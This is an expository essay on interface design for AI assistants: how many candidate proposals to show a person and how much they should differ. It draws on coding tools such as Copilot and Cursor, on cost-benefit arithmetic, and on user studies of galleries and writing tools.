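# How many AI proposals to show a person, and how different they should be

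## The design question: how many proposals, and how different

Many AI systems can produce several candidate answers to one request and let a person choose. Programmers choose among pieces of code, and other people choose among email replies, pictures, films or travel plans. The designer of such a system has to decide how many candidates to show and how much they should differ.

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a function that removes duplicate customers from a list. The assistant could show one version. It could show three approaches: one deletes only exact matches, another treats records with the same email address as one customer, and the last also merges near-matches, such as "J. Smith" and "John Smith" at the same street address. Or it could show ten versions that all delete exact matches and differ only in variable names and loop style.

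Each complete candidate is a proposal, and the number of proposals shown for one decision is the set size, written *k*. The three approaches have variety, which means they differ in ways that matter to the person choosing. The ten versions have redundancy, the opposite of variety, because the same customers disappear from the list whichever version the developer picks. Variety doesn't always match the amount of difference in the text. Two functions can differ on every line and do the same thing, and changing one comparison can delete customers the business wanted to keep.

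Reading effort is the time and work a person spends examining one more proposal. Discriminability is how reliably the person can tell which of two proposals is better for them. Our developer can quickly see that exact matching is stricter than near-matching, but needs a test or some luck to notice that the near-matching version merges a father and son who share a name and an address.

Control is the degree to which the outcome would have been different if the person had wanted something different. Suppose one developer wants near-matches merged and another wants them left alone. If both pick from the ten exact-match versions, they get the same behaviour, so picking gave them no control over it. The three approaches would let them choose different behaviours. But someone or something (the composer of the set) decided which three to show, and a developer who wanted duplicates flagged for a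 human to check would still have to ask again.

### What an extra proposal changes

The obvious reason to add a proposal is that it might be the good one. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right or wanted answer. If each proposal independently has probability *p* of being good, the coverage of a set of *k* proposals is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at one half, coverage is 50% for one proposal, 87.5% for three and 99.9% for ten. If the ten are copies of one another, coverage stays at 50%.

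The time it takes to read each version is a reason to show fewer. Suppose the developer needs four minutes to read a version, always recognises one that works, and needs thirty minutes to write the function by hand if none does. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the two effects trade off.

| What the developer reads | Reading time | Chance that none works | Expected total time |
|---|---|---|---|
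| One version | 4 min | 50% | 19 min |
| Three independent approaches | 12 min | 12.5% | about 16 min |
| Ten independent approaches | 40 min | 0.1% | about 40 min |
| Ten near-copies | 40 min | 50% | 55 min |

This calculation simplifies in two ways. First, it treats the three approaches as independent, which is rarely true when they come from one model, because a model that misreads the request once will probably misread it all three times. Real coverage then falls between the figures for independent proposals and for copies. Second, the table assumes the developer reads everything. A developer who stops at the first version that works reads about two of the ten independent ones on average, which lowers the expected total to about eight minutes. So a large set adds a lot of reading time mainly for people who want to compare versions rather than take the first one that is good enough.

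The remaining effect is that the person may pick the wrong proposal. Suppose a system's first choice is right 70% of the time, its second 15% and its third 10%. Showing all three raises coverage from 70% to 95%. But a person who picks among them at random is right only about 32% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who sees only the first choice and accepts it. To beat that 70%, the person has to pick the right answer in at least 74% of the cases where it is shown. How much extra proposals help therefore depends on discriminability, and when it is too low, they do harm.

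### How products set the number

Inline code completion tools show few proposals at once. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the assistant GitHub Copilot still showed one suggestion at a time in November 2026, as dimmed text at the cursor. The Tab key accepts it and Escape dismisses it. To see any alternatives, the developer has to hover over the suggestion and page through them with "next" and "previous" controls. GitHub notes that the developer can also reject them all. Another shortcut accepts only the next word, which gives the developer some control over the result without a second proposal. Copilot Arena, a research extension from Carnegie Mellon, shows two suggestions and hides which models wrote them. It shows two partly so that the researchers can rank the models by what developers choose.

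For larger jobs, several tools now run one prompt many times and let the user choose among the results, a practice called "best-of-N". OpenAI added it to its coding agent Codex in June 2025, according to an announcement quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. In February 2026, GitHub began letting users assign an issue (a logged bug or request) to Claude, Codex, Copilot or all three, with each agent submitting its own draft change for review (GitHub, 2026). In *Pick your agent*, GitHub pitches this as a way for developers to see how the agents weigh tradeoffs and reach different solutions.

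The code editor Cursor has moved the option to get many proposals further from the default. It used to have a switch between one agent and several. Version 3, released in April 2026, introduced a typed command, /best-of-n, that runs the same task on each model the user names, in separate copies of the project. A parent agent comments on the results, and the user picks one or asks to merge parts of several. In *Why do I miss 'multi-models' toggle?*, zhaoxi2000 asked where the old switch had gone in a version from July 2026 and was told that Cursor had moved it on purpose. The switch now appears only when a user starts a new agent in the cloud, so developers who want several attempts on their own machines have to know the command.

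Some users were angry about the change. One wrote that getting several proposals for a user interface had been the reason to use Cursor at all. Others had never seen the point of multiple proposals. In an earlier thread on the same forum, *What’s the point of multiple agents?*, people complained mostly about the effort of reading the results. One developer objected that every extra agent adds a whole review session per message, and preferred to spend that time improving the prompt. Another found it difficult to read and compare code, and asked for a running version of each result so they could compare them by using them. These few people felt strongly enough to post, so their comments don't show what most developers want.

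The developer who disliked reviewing several versions liked running several models to hunt for bugs. This makes sense because the reader can act on every bug report and doesn't have to choose among them. The same developer once asked four models a question, got the same finding from each, and still valued having four explanations of it. Whether similar outputs are redundant therefore depends on what the person wants from them.

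Where toolmakers give a number, it is small. Emdash's *Best of N*, a guide to running coding agents side by side, advises starting with two or three, because more "gets hard to compare". Superset's *Race Agents on One Task* uses three, and only when "reviewing three diffs is cheaper than iterating on one" (a diff is a listing of the changed lines). To reduce the reading, it suggests asking each agent to list its changed files and tradeoffs in a closing message, then reading those messages first and discarding any attempt that misunderstood the task before opening its code. It treats the natural variation between runs of a single agent as reason enough to race it against itself. When the developer doesn't know which of two designs is right, it suggests steering one run toward each instead of leaving the differences to chance.

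Products outside programming tend to show more proposals at once. Smart Reply, which Google introduced for email in 2015, put three short answers under a message. From 2022, the image generator Midjourney popularized a grid of four pictures. Streaming services and online shops show scrollable rows of recommendations, often with dozens of items. The time it takes to look at each proposal probably explains a good part of this difference. A person can take in a picture or a film poster in about a second, while reading a change to a large program can take an hour.

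### What design guidelines advise

Apple published the most direct advice in June 2019, in its interface guidelines for machine learning. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, reproduce five recommendations on multiple options. Designers should:

- prefer diverse options, balancing the accuracy of a response against the diversity of the set;
- avoid too many, since people must evaluate each one before choosing;
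- list the most likely option first, and perhaps select it by default;
- make options easy to distinguish, with a short description of each where they look alike;
- learn from what people select, when that makes sense.

Apple gives no figure for "too many", and its recommendations can conflict with one another. A designer who balances accuracy against diversity will sometimes replace the second most likely answer, because it resembles the first, with a less likely one that differs. Selecting the top option by default lets people finish "without reading through every option", in Apple's words, but the set then works much like a single proposal with backups.

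Google and Microsoft tie the number of proposals to the AI's uncertainty. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a guidebook for AI designers, presents a list of the most likely answers as a way to show confidence without a percentage, as in "This photo might be of New York, Tokyo, or Los Angeles." Google's designers consider such a list especially useful when confidence is low, because it prompts people to rely on their own judgement. They leave the length of the list to user testing. Microsoft's version is to disambiguate before acting. Microsoft's *Google Search* gives the example of a July 2020 search in which the engine could not tell whether the user wanted the Migos song "Stir Fry" or the food, and offered both.

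A generative model can give different outputs for the same input. In *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Weisz, He and colleagues at IBM (2024) therefore advise designers to generate multiple outputs, help users sort them and draw attention to the differences. They add that the outputs may be "either hidden or visible to the user", so a system can generate more candidates than it shows. For example, it can write fifty functions, test them all and show one. Weisz and colleagues also distinguish two goals a user may have, to refine something until it meets set criteria or to explore what is possible. The same number of proposals probably wouldn't suit both.

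These guidelines provide little evidence about how many proposals to show. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, sorted 194 guideline statements from Apple, Google and Microsoft and found 11 about multiple options. They note that Apple's document has no references or data behind it. Microsoft asked design practitioners whether its guidelines were clear and applicable, but that study did not test whether users choose better. The IBM principles are based on a literature review, feedback from designers and use by two product teams. All four companies' guidelines seem to be the considered judgement of people who build interfaces.

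### Four views

Designers and researchers have defended roughly four answers to the question:

- Show one: the system searches as widely as it likes in private, presents its best proposal, and lets the person accept it, edit it or ask again.
- Show many and organise them: the person gets a large set, with groups, filters or a map to make it manageable.
- Show a few that differ: the system picks a small set for its variety, so that each proposal stands for a different way of meeting the request.
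- Let the system's uncertainty set the number: the person sees a prediction set, which is a set of answers that grows as the system becomes less certain and that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, say 95% of the time.

Much of the disagreement is about how long extra proposals take to review. Someone thinking of code review, where each proposal takes minutes or hours, will lean toward showing one. Pictures are quick to judge, so someone who has them in mind will see little reason to limit the number. Experiments on set size can settle some of this, task by task, though a result from film posters may not apply to software.

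There is also a dispute over whether people can use the variety they are given. The case for showing a few different proposals assumes that the developer will notice that one function merges near-matches, understand how that affects the customer list, and choose accordingly. If people mostly take the first proposal, the system has given up some accuracy for variety that mostly goes unused. Prediction sets have a similar problem, since a guarantee that the right answer is in the set does not ensure that the person will find it.

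The deepest disagreement is about what counts as control. If control means having alternatives in view, three approaches give more of it than one. But it can also mean being able to change the result, and then a developer who sees a single function and types "also merge near-matches" has all the control they could want. That developer has to know what to ask for, though. Someone who had never thought about near-matches would learn of the possibility only if the composer had included it among the proposals.

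## The case for showing one proposal

When a programmer using inline completion pauses, grey text may appear at the cursor without being requested. They then have to decide whether to read it while holding in mind the line they were about to write. People typing messages on phone keyboards are in the same position. GitHub, in *The road to better completions*, calls completion the most widely used feature of Copilot, so for many programmers this happens all day. Designers of these tools treat attention as the scarce resource, because a model can produce another suggestion in a fraction of a second but the person has to stop and look at it.

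### When a proposal is worth reading

Let *p* be the chance that the person accepts a proposal, *s* the time an accepted proposal saves, and *c* its reading cost in time. The person pays *c* for every proposal they read and gets *s* only from the ones they accept. Showing a proposal therefore saves time on average only if

*p* × *s* > *c*

Suppose a programmer takes 3 seconds to read a suggestion, accepts 30% of first suggestions, and saves 20 seconds with each one accepted. A first suggestion then saves an average of 6 seconds, or 3 after subtracting the reading time. A second suggestion is useful only if it raises the chance of acceptance enough to make up for the time spent reading it. If it raises that chance by 5 percentage points, it saves an average of 1 second but takes 3 seconds to read, a net loss of 2 seconds.

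| Proposal | Added chance of acceptance | Expected saving | Reading cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 points | 6 s | 3 s | +3 s |
| Second, beside the first | 5 points | 1 s | 3 s | −2 s |
| Second, read only after rejecting the first | 5 points | 1 s | 2.1 s | −1.1 s |
| Second, independent and as good as the first | 21 points | 4.2 s | 3 s | +1.2 s |

The argument stops working in the last row, because a second suggestion that is truly independent of the first would be worth showing. The case for showing one proposal therefore assumes that second suggestions are usually weak or redundant. That seems plausible when a single model is predicting the next few words of code and has already put its best guess first.

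Dividing both sides by *s* gives a threshold: a proposal must add more than *c*/*s* to the chance of acceptance, or 15 points with these numbers. A first proposal with less than a 15% chance of acceptance isn't worth showing. A second can add at most 1 − *p*, so it isn't worth reading if the programmer accepts the first more than 85% of the time. By this calculation, better models strengthen the case for showing one proposal.

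The 3 seconds are about right. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers did a short task with Copilot, then watched a recording of their session and labeled what they had been doing at each moment. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity, while writing new functionality took 14%. The sessions averaged 12 minutes and Copilot showed about a thousand suggestions in all, so the programmers spent roughly three and a half seconds checking each one. They accepted 34% of the suggestions. Eleven of the 21 had never used Copilot, and newcomers may check more slowly. Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so the study measures how long people spent checking suggestions but can't show whether the suggestions were worth that time.

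The saving *s* is harder to estimate, partly because any time spent repairing a suggestion after accepting it reduces the saving. Some programmers in the study accepted suggestions before checking them properly, either to see them with colour highlighting or to find out where the next suggestion would lead. They later edited 53% of those suggestions, compared with 18% of the ones they had checked first.

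On a phone, *s* can fall to zero. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (Li and Feit, 2026) cites eye-tracking research in which picking a suggested word took up to three times as much effort as pressing a key. Someone who has typed "th" gains nothing by looking up to find "the", but would probably gain by looking up to find "tomorrow" after typing "to".

An older experiment suggests that people don't always notice when suggestions slow them down. Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, asked people to copy text on a phone keyboard that always showed suggestions, never showed them, or showed them only above a probability threshold. The more readily suggestions appeared, the fewer keys people pressed and the more they liked the keyboard, but the slower they typed on average. This supports the rule but also exposes a weakness in it,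 because people may prefer pressing fewer keys to finishing sooner, and a designer who measures only time would overlook that preference.

Li and Feit also tested a single suggestion more directly, though only on simulated typists, which learned by trial and error where to look and what to press. Putting the top suggestion in the text field, with a keyboard shortcut to accept it, improved their typing. The gain may have come more from the position and the shortcut than from showing only one suggestion. Higher accuracy did not always help, since above roughly 60–70% the simulated typists began to rely on suggestions too much and made more mistakes.

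### Showing nothing

If the first proposal should appear only when it is worth showing, the system needs a way to hide those that aren't. Mozannar and colleagues later built an early filter for this. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter could hide 25% of code suggestions, and that programmers would have rejected 95% of the hidden ones.

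De Moor and colleagues work at JetBrains, which makes programming software. At first, only 31% of the completions their model generated reached the screen. Often, the others didn't appear because the programmer had typed something else in the meantime. Programmers accepted 31% of the completions they saw, or about one in ten of all those generated. To reduce this waste, the team added two small classifiers. A "trigger" uses signals such as typing speed to determine whether to call the language model, and a "filter" determines whether to show the resulting completion.

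In live tests the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. But acceptance rates rise whenever a tool shows fewer weak suggestions, so a tool could achieve a high rate by showing very few suggestions. A more useful measure is the share of all code that came from completions, which fell by 10% to 14% with the filter, although the groups were too small (62 to 151 programmers each) for the drop to be statistically significant. In a much larger test of the trigger, with about 3,500 programmers, the share fell by a statistically significant 2.4% while acceptance rose by 2.7%. So withholding suggestions did remove some completions that people would have used. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much reading time it saved, which de Moor and colleagues didn't measure. When they looked at the classifiers' mistakes, they found that accepting or rejecting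 a completion was often a matter of personal preference.

*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) reports a bigger effect from a similar trigger. The trigger suppressed 35% of calls to the model, and the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. But only nine developers used the tool regularly, and the study compared acceptance before and after the trigger was added, with no control group. Even if developers would have rejected every suppressed suggestion, removing those suggestions would have raised acceptance only to about 28%, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the tasks or the developers' familiarity with the tool.

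The cleanest evidence comes from GitHub Copilot. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's engineers, gives "Earn each intervention" as a design principle, because a correct edit can still be unwanted at that moment. Models trained to lean toward silence in ambiguous cases did better with real users, and the new model offered nothing in 47% of a set of recorded editing situations. Copilot could also show a suggestion again in a different visual format after the programmer had ignored it. In a randomised test with the model held fixed, stopping these repeats cut dismissals by 22.4%, with no significant change in how many suggestions people accepted or how much of the accepted text they kept. A repeat is about as redundant as a second proposal can be, and here it interrupted people with no measurable benefit.

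The same engineers give an example of how Copilot chooses a single proposal. A programmer has written a `Penguin` class and a function that feeds penguins fish, and now types `class Fa`. The previous version of Copilot always tried to complete the text at the cursor first, so it offered `FastingPenguin`. The new model offers `Fish`, as if the "a" were a typo. The programmer could want either, but Copilot can show only one. A wrong guess does little harm, because the programmer just keeps typing, and each letter gives the model better evidence for its next guess. This is probably the best reason to show one proposal at a time in inline completion, since the person gets updated guesses as they type and never has to stop to compare options.

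### Review as the bottleneck

A coding agent may spend an hour changing twenty files, and the developer may need half an hour to review the result. The threshold *c*/*s* doesn't depend on the scale, so if half an hour of review saves 200 minutes of work, a second version still has to add 15 points. But *s* is the time it would take to get a good result some other way, and a developer using an agent rarely has to write the code by hand. Usually they can explain what was wrong and ask again. If that takes ten minutes, a second version prepared in advance saves at most ten minutes, since the developer would have to review a new version in either case. The second version also comes from the original request, which may have been the problem.

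The developer who objected to extra review sessions in *What's the point of multiple agents?* argues that a better prompt raises the chance of a good result for the rest of the conversation, whereas a review only shows whether one attempt turned out well. As a rule of thumb, the same developer suggests asking whether you would assign several people to the task. For writing a single feature, the answer is probably no. Another user wants just "the only one perfect", and a Cursor staff member concedes in the thread that comparing several models on one task has a narrow use.

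The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reached a similar position in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*. He was sceptical at first about running several agents at once, because he could review and merge only one significant change at a time and a single agent already produced code faster than he could check it. He then started running agents in parallel, but on different jobs, such as trying out a new library, explaining how part of an old system works, or clearing minor warnings. Most of these need little review or produce code he doesn't intend to keep. He also borrowed the technique of giving an agent a hard problem only to learn where the difficulties lie, then throwing away its code.

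Willison also explains why some code takes much more effort to review. When code arrives "out of nowhere", the reviewer has to work out what it is for and whether the approach suits the project before checking any details. A reviewer who has already chosen the approach and written the specification only has to confirm that the code matches it. Several competing versions of a loosely described feature are therefore the hardest kind of code to review, because each may rest on a different approach. These are a few people's accounts of their own work, and none of them timed it, but they agree with each other and with the toolmakers who advise against having more than two or three agents compete on the same task.

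### Many candidates, one winner

In a newer version of the case for one proposal, the system generates many candidates, ranks them with tests or a judging model, and shows only the top-ranked one.

Generating several candidates and showing only the best can greatly increase the expected gain. Suppose the system generates ten independent candidates, each with the same 30% chance of acceptance as the earlier suggestion. The chance that at least one is good is 97%. If the system always finds a good one when there is one, the person still reads a single proposal, and its expected gain rises from 3 seconds to about 16. If the system finds one 60% of the time, the gain is about 9 seconds. If it picks at random, the gain stays at 3 seconds, and generating the other nine candidates wastes computing.

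So the result depends on the selector, and weak tests limit it in a way that extra candidates can't fix. Suppose that correct functions always pass the tests and that incorrect ones slip through with probability *f*. When the system generates many candidates and shows one that passed, the chance that it is correct is about

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is now the chance that any one candidate is correct. With *p* at 30% and *f* at 10%, the winner is correct 81% of the time. On a harder task, where only 5% of candidates are correct, the same tests leave the winner correct about 34% of the time. Generating a thousand more makes it likelier that something passes, but the proportion of good ones among those that pass stays the same. Only better tests or better candidates raise it.

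Some coding tools already pick a winner among competing solutions. In version 2.2, from December 2025, Cursor began judging parallel runs automatically. When all the agents finish, a judge examines the logic of each solution, explores the codebase to check it, marks one as best and explains why. *Judging*, part of the documentation for CoderFlow, which also runs agents side by side, describes judge agents that can read the competing results but not change them, and that score each one for quality, correctness and completeness. Both tools keep the losing versions available, so the judge's choice shows the developer where to start reading. A developer who trusts the judge can stop after that version, but checking the decision means reading several, which is the work the judge was supposed to save.

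Some of Cursor's users wanted the judge to combine the best parts of each attempt instead of just choosing one, because one plan is rarely better than another in every respect. One user already does this by hand. They have two or three models write separate answers, then have a stronger model extract the best of each, and they find this works better than picking a winner. This seems sensible for plans and written answers, but combined code is a new candidate that none of the earlier tests covered, so it needs testing again.

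### Who decides what is best

The main objection to automatic selection is that the machine makes a choice the person used to make. How much this matters depends on what the tests can measure. If seven of ten sorting functions fail to sort a list, nobody loses control when the system discards those seven, because no developer wanted them. The same goes for code that doesn't compile, or a bug fix that leaves the bug in place.

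For the duplicate-customer function, however, a test can check that exact duplicates disappear, but the exact-match, same-email and near-match versions would all pass. Which version is best depends on whether the business would rather send two catalogues to one household or merge a father's record with his son's. A judge that picks one version makes that choice for everyone who types the same request, and they may never learn that there was a choice.

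The current judges are weakest on this kind of question. When a user asked what the judge in Cursor takes into account, a member of staff replied that it doesn't specifically optimise for code size, style, architectural choices or cost, and said that "best" can be a little subjective. Competent developers disagree about these things. The show-or-withhold rule also ignores such differences, since it gives every accepted proposal the same value. If a developer accepts the exact-match version, the rule counts that as a success even if they would have been much happier with near-matching. Seeing only one version may also anchor them on it.

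Defenders of the single proposal can reply that the person should make such choices before the system writes anything. Willison does this when he specifies the approach himself, which gives him control without having to read alternatives. If the person hasn't thought of a choice, the system can ask about it. In *Multi Agent Planning (LLM Council)*, a developer whose four agents kept producing plans with only subtle differences proposed having another agent find the differences, ask the human about them, and merge the plans into one. For the customer list, the system could ask a question such as "Should two people with the same surname and address count as one customer?" Most people could answer that in seconds, instead of spending twelve minutes reading three functions.

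Comparing the hidden candidates is an attractive idea because it shows the system what to ask. But questions interrupt people too, so each one has to be worth the time it takes to read. The system also has to tell the differences that matter from the ones that don't, and the candidates have to differ in the first place. If all ten delete only exact matches, comparing them will never show the system that it should ask what to do about "J. Smith".

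## The case for showing many and organising them

People often find out what they want by looking at results, so they can't always answer questions about it beforehand. *Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a writer who asks a language model for a story about a rabbit. The model makes the rabbit curious and adventurous, and the writer realises only on reading the story that they wanted a shy one. They rewrite the request, get a shy rabbit and continue from there, and may never consider a story in which the rabbit is the villain.

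People who favour large sets argue that a system should show dozens or even hundreds of proposals and focus on arranging them well. They point out that a person can take parts from several proposals, so one that nobody would accept whole may still be useful. They also argue that the calculations favouring small sets overestimate how much people have to read, because they are based on reading every proposal in full, and a good layout lets people skip most of the text.

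### Browsing instead of specifying

An early system of this kind came from computer graphics. An artist who lights a virtual scene has to choose the type, position and direction of each lamp, and can't easily predict from those settings how the picture will look. A computer can search for the best settings only if someone writes a formula for what makes a picture good. The system in *Design Galleries* (Marks, Andalman and colleagues, 1997) needed only a formula for how much two pictures differ, which is easier to write. It produced a large, varied collection of pictures in advance, overnight if necessary, for the artist to browse. Marks and colleagues recommended this approach even for a user with "absolutely no idea what is desired".

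For lighting, the program typically generates 4,000 random lamps, makes a tiny picture of the scene under each, and discards the ones that are too dark. It then fills the gallery one picture at a time. If *G* is the gallery so far and *d*(*q*, *r*) is the difference in brightness between pictures *q* and *r*, the program adds the picture *q* with the largest value of

min *d*(*q*, *r*), taken over all *r* in *G*

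It adds the picture that differs most from its closest match in the gallery. A near-copy of a picture already there scores almost zero, so it is unlikely to be added.

The finished gallery holds 584 pictures, but the artist sees only eight at first. Clicking one opens a row of eight similar pictures, and clicking one of those opens eight more. The three levels hold 8, 64 and 512 pictures, and the artist can reach any of them by looking at no more than 24. At one second per picture, that takes at most 24 seconds, compared with almost ten minutes for the whole gallery. A fourth level would add 4,096 pictures to the gallery, but the artist would have to look at only eight more to reach any of them.

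This works only if each picture is a good guide to the ones beneath it. If the artist picks the right branch 80% of the time at each of the first two rows, they reach the right final row 64% of the time. Marks and colleagues say that their program sometimes grouped dissimilar lights together. For other tasks, they tried a flat map of 256 small pictures, with similar ones close to each other. Their only evidence about users is that both layouts had supporters among the people who informally tried them.

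Lighting also suits the argument about combining parts, because the effects of separate lamps add up. An artist can drag several pictures onto a palette, adjust the brightness of each lamp and see the scene with all of them on.

When Marks and colleagues chose a poor formula for difference, their program produced results such as pendulums with extremely short rods that spun extremely fast. The formula counted these as very different from the rest, but they added nothing an animator would want. Any system that searches for variety can have this problem. Deciding which differences to measure was the hardest part of building a gallery, and the person who browses it has no say in that decision.

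### Making several before judging any

Suh and colleagues base part of their argument on an experiment with human designers. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (2010), Dow, Glassco and colleagues asked 33 people, mostly students, to design a web advertisement for a magazine. Each person made five drafts and a final version. One group received feedback after each draft. The other made three drafts before getting any feedback, then two more before the next round. Both groups had the same amount of time and feedback.

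The people who made several drafts before getting feedback did better than those who got feedback after each draft. Their final ads drew 445 clicks per million showings, compared with 398, and experts who didn't know which group had made which ad rated theirs 24.4 out of 50, compared with 21.7. Their drafts were more varied, and they gained more confidence. None of the 16 took the feedback as negative, while eight of the 17 in the other group did.

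The difference in clicks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the whole campaign produced 501 clicks and the better group would have had only about 31 fewer at the other group's rate. More importantly, both groups made the same number of drafts by hand, so the experiment tests when to judge alternatives and provides little evidence about how many a machine should show. Variety did not predict clicks or ratings, and the participants with design experience made less varied drafts and better ads. Dow and colleagues suggest that people learned by comparing the feedback on several drafts at once, which fits these results better than the idea that variety itself improved the ads.

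A later study, *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, also found that people who developed prototypes in parallel explored more widely and produced more successful designs. In a survey afterwards, participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits. People's own accounts may therefore be a poor measure of how much alternatives help them, and much of the evidence for the writing tools below comes from such accounts.

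### Arranging text

Text takes much longer to look through than pictures. Suh and colleagues' writing tool, Luminate, produces 40 responses to each request. In their study, each response could run to 150 words, so reading all 40 could take about 25 minutes, as long as the writing task itself.

To avoid this, Luminate first has a language model list dimensions along which the response could vary, such as genre, setting and tone, with several possible values for each. The model then writes 40 responses, each to match a randomly chosen value for every dimension. The responses appear as dots. If the writer selects "genre", the dots line up by genre, and adding "setting" spreads them over a grid. Zooming in turns each dot into a title, then keywords, a summary and the full text. The writer can request more responses in one part of the grid. If the writer adds a dimension, such as time period,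 Luminate revises the existing responses to fit it.

The study allowed up to five dimensions with eight values each and three more with five levels each, which gives about four million combinations. Forty responses cover almost none of these. The labels may therefore be more useful than the responses, because they show the writer what could vary, including in combinations that no response covers.

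Fourteen professional writers tried Luminate, and all agreed that its dimensions helped them think about what mattered for their task. One, who was writing an email asking a translator to leave a project, had never thought about how much empathy to show. Ten said they preferred Luminate to ChatGPT for creative writing. However, nobody did the same task with both, so they were comparing Luminate with their memories of ChatGPT, and they gave their opinions to the people who had built Luminate. Eight of them used it for about two more weeks and still preferred it for brainstorming, but they had chosen to continue when invited.

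Reza, Dushniku and colleagues (2023) compared their editor, ABScribe, with an ordinary editor that had a chat assistant. ABScribe keeps alternative versions of a phrase, sentence or paragraph at the same place in the document. When the writer moves the mouse over a button, another version appears there, so they can read it in context. A sidebar lists all the versions. Twelve writers used each tool for one task. In each task, they made eight versions of a title or subject line, eight of a sentence and eight of a paragraph.

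The writers reported a much lower workload with ABScribe than with the ordinary editor, by 1.2 standard deviations. One writer using the ordinary editor couldn't find a version they had liked, gave up about halfway and used whatever was at hand. Everyone made 24 versions with each tool, so the study shows that a tool's design can make a large set easier to handle, but not that a large set is better than a small one. Layout may not explain all of the difference in workload, because ABScribe also turned the writers' instructions into reusable buttons. Reza and colleagues measured how the writers felt about the work but had no one judge the finished texts.

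Their task also shows how much a person can gain by combining parts. Eight versions of each of three passages make 512 possible texts (8 × 8 × 8), and the writer has to read only 24 short pieces to choose among them. The pieces have to fit together, though, and one writer worried that changing small parts separately would make the tone uneven. Some writers liked seeing the versions listed one below another, especially when they wanted to merge two, so hiding all but one version isn't always the best layout.

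### A pane of ten code suggestions

In 2022, programmers using GitHub Copilot could press Ctrl+Enter to open a separate pane with up to ten suggestions. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers use Copilot and noticed two kinds of work. In "acceleration", the programmer knows what to write and wants to finish sooner. In "exploration", the programmer is unsure how to proceed and looks through Copilot's suggestions for ideas.

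Fourteen of the 20 used the pane when they were exploring. Some searched it as they would a programming forum. Five took only the pieces they wanted, including one who had forgotten how to declare a data structure in Java and copied just that line from a longer suggestion. Another studied the first suggestion, saw that it didn't call a function they needed, and looked for a similar suggestion that did.

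Some also treated repetition as a sign that Copilot was confident. One programmer, who had never used a networking library, saw that several suggestions called the same method from it and then accepted the first suggestion at the cursor. Repetition is weak evidence that the code is right, because a model that has learned a mistake can repeat it in several suggestions.

Five programmers disliked the pane and said it added to their mental load. One wanted to see the code where it would go, which ABScribe makes possible for text, and another had trouble telling the suggestions apart.

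Barke and colleagues also found a programmer who had turned Copilot off before the study because its automatic suggestions were distracting, but who always preferred the pane to suggestions at the cursor. Ten suggestions a person asks for may bother them less than one that appears while they are typing. If so, the case for showing one proposal inline is partly a case against interrupting people, and it applies less to sets they open themselves.

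Fifteen of these 20 programmers were from universities, and the group used an early model whose suggestions were usually a few lines long. Their habits may therefore not carry over to the much larger changes that agents write.

### Comparing the work of agents

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of longer work by an AI agent, describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds the price for residents. The teacher checks the agent's steps but, not knowing that residency affects the price, sees nothing wrong and has to pay a surcharge at the door.

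They propose letting the agent finish, then showing the choices it could have made differently. They tested this on data analysis, where researchers can reasonably disagree about which statistical model to use or which factors to control for. Each column of their display is one complete analysis. The columns are ordered from the lowest result to the highest, and marks in the rows below show the choices made in each. A reader can compare analyses without starting from the code, which is still there to check.

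The 48 participants knew some statistics, but when the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative model or factor. Another ten said only that they would change the model or factors in some way. This supports the claim that people often can't ask for an alternative because they haven't thought of it. About two-thirds preferred the display with several analyses to the display with just one, although they found it more demanding.

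Other recent tools break proposals into smaller units. *LLMartini* (2025) divides the answers of several models into segments by meaning, highlights how they compare and lets the user assemble a new answer from them. In a user study, people finished faster and reported less mental load with it than when they compared and combined answers in the conventional way. *Evalet* (2025) extracts fragments from many outputs by what each fragment does, and maps these instead of the whole outputs.

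*Beyond One Output* (2026) presents a way to visualise what a model produces when someone runs the same prompt many times. This helps people who are revising a prompt, because a single good output might be luck. They need to know how often the model does something and whether a new wording changes that. They therefore need a large set of outputs, including near-copies, which show how common a result is. But they don't have to choose a proposal from the set.

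### Exploring and picking

These systems offer two separate benefits. People can learn what is possible and what they want by exploring a large set, and they may get a better result by picking from it than from a small one. Most of the evidence above is about exploring.

Suppose an assistant writes forty versions of the duplicate-customer function and arranges them in a grid. The rows show how duplicates are matched (exact, same email or near match), and the columns show what happens to them (delete, merge or flag for a human to check). A developer who wants duplicates flagged can go straight to that column and review one function from it. At four minutes per function, this takes four minutes, while reviewing all forty would take 160.

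But the developer learned this from six headings, which the assistant could have asked about before writing any code. For code like this, exploring requires many possibilities but not many finished proposals. The headings also have to be accurate, since a developer who relies on them won't notice a misplaced function until they review it.

Headings are less useful for a picture or a story. "Sombre" can describe many ways to light a room, and an artist may not know which one they want until they see it. Large sets therefore make most sense when people judge by looking, can do so quickly and haven't settled on a goal. One writer who used Luminate for more than two weeks saw it as a tool for the blank page, before actually producing a piece.

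When the goal is fixed, as with a bug that needs fixing, exploring adds little, and the system can test the candidates in private.

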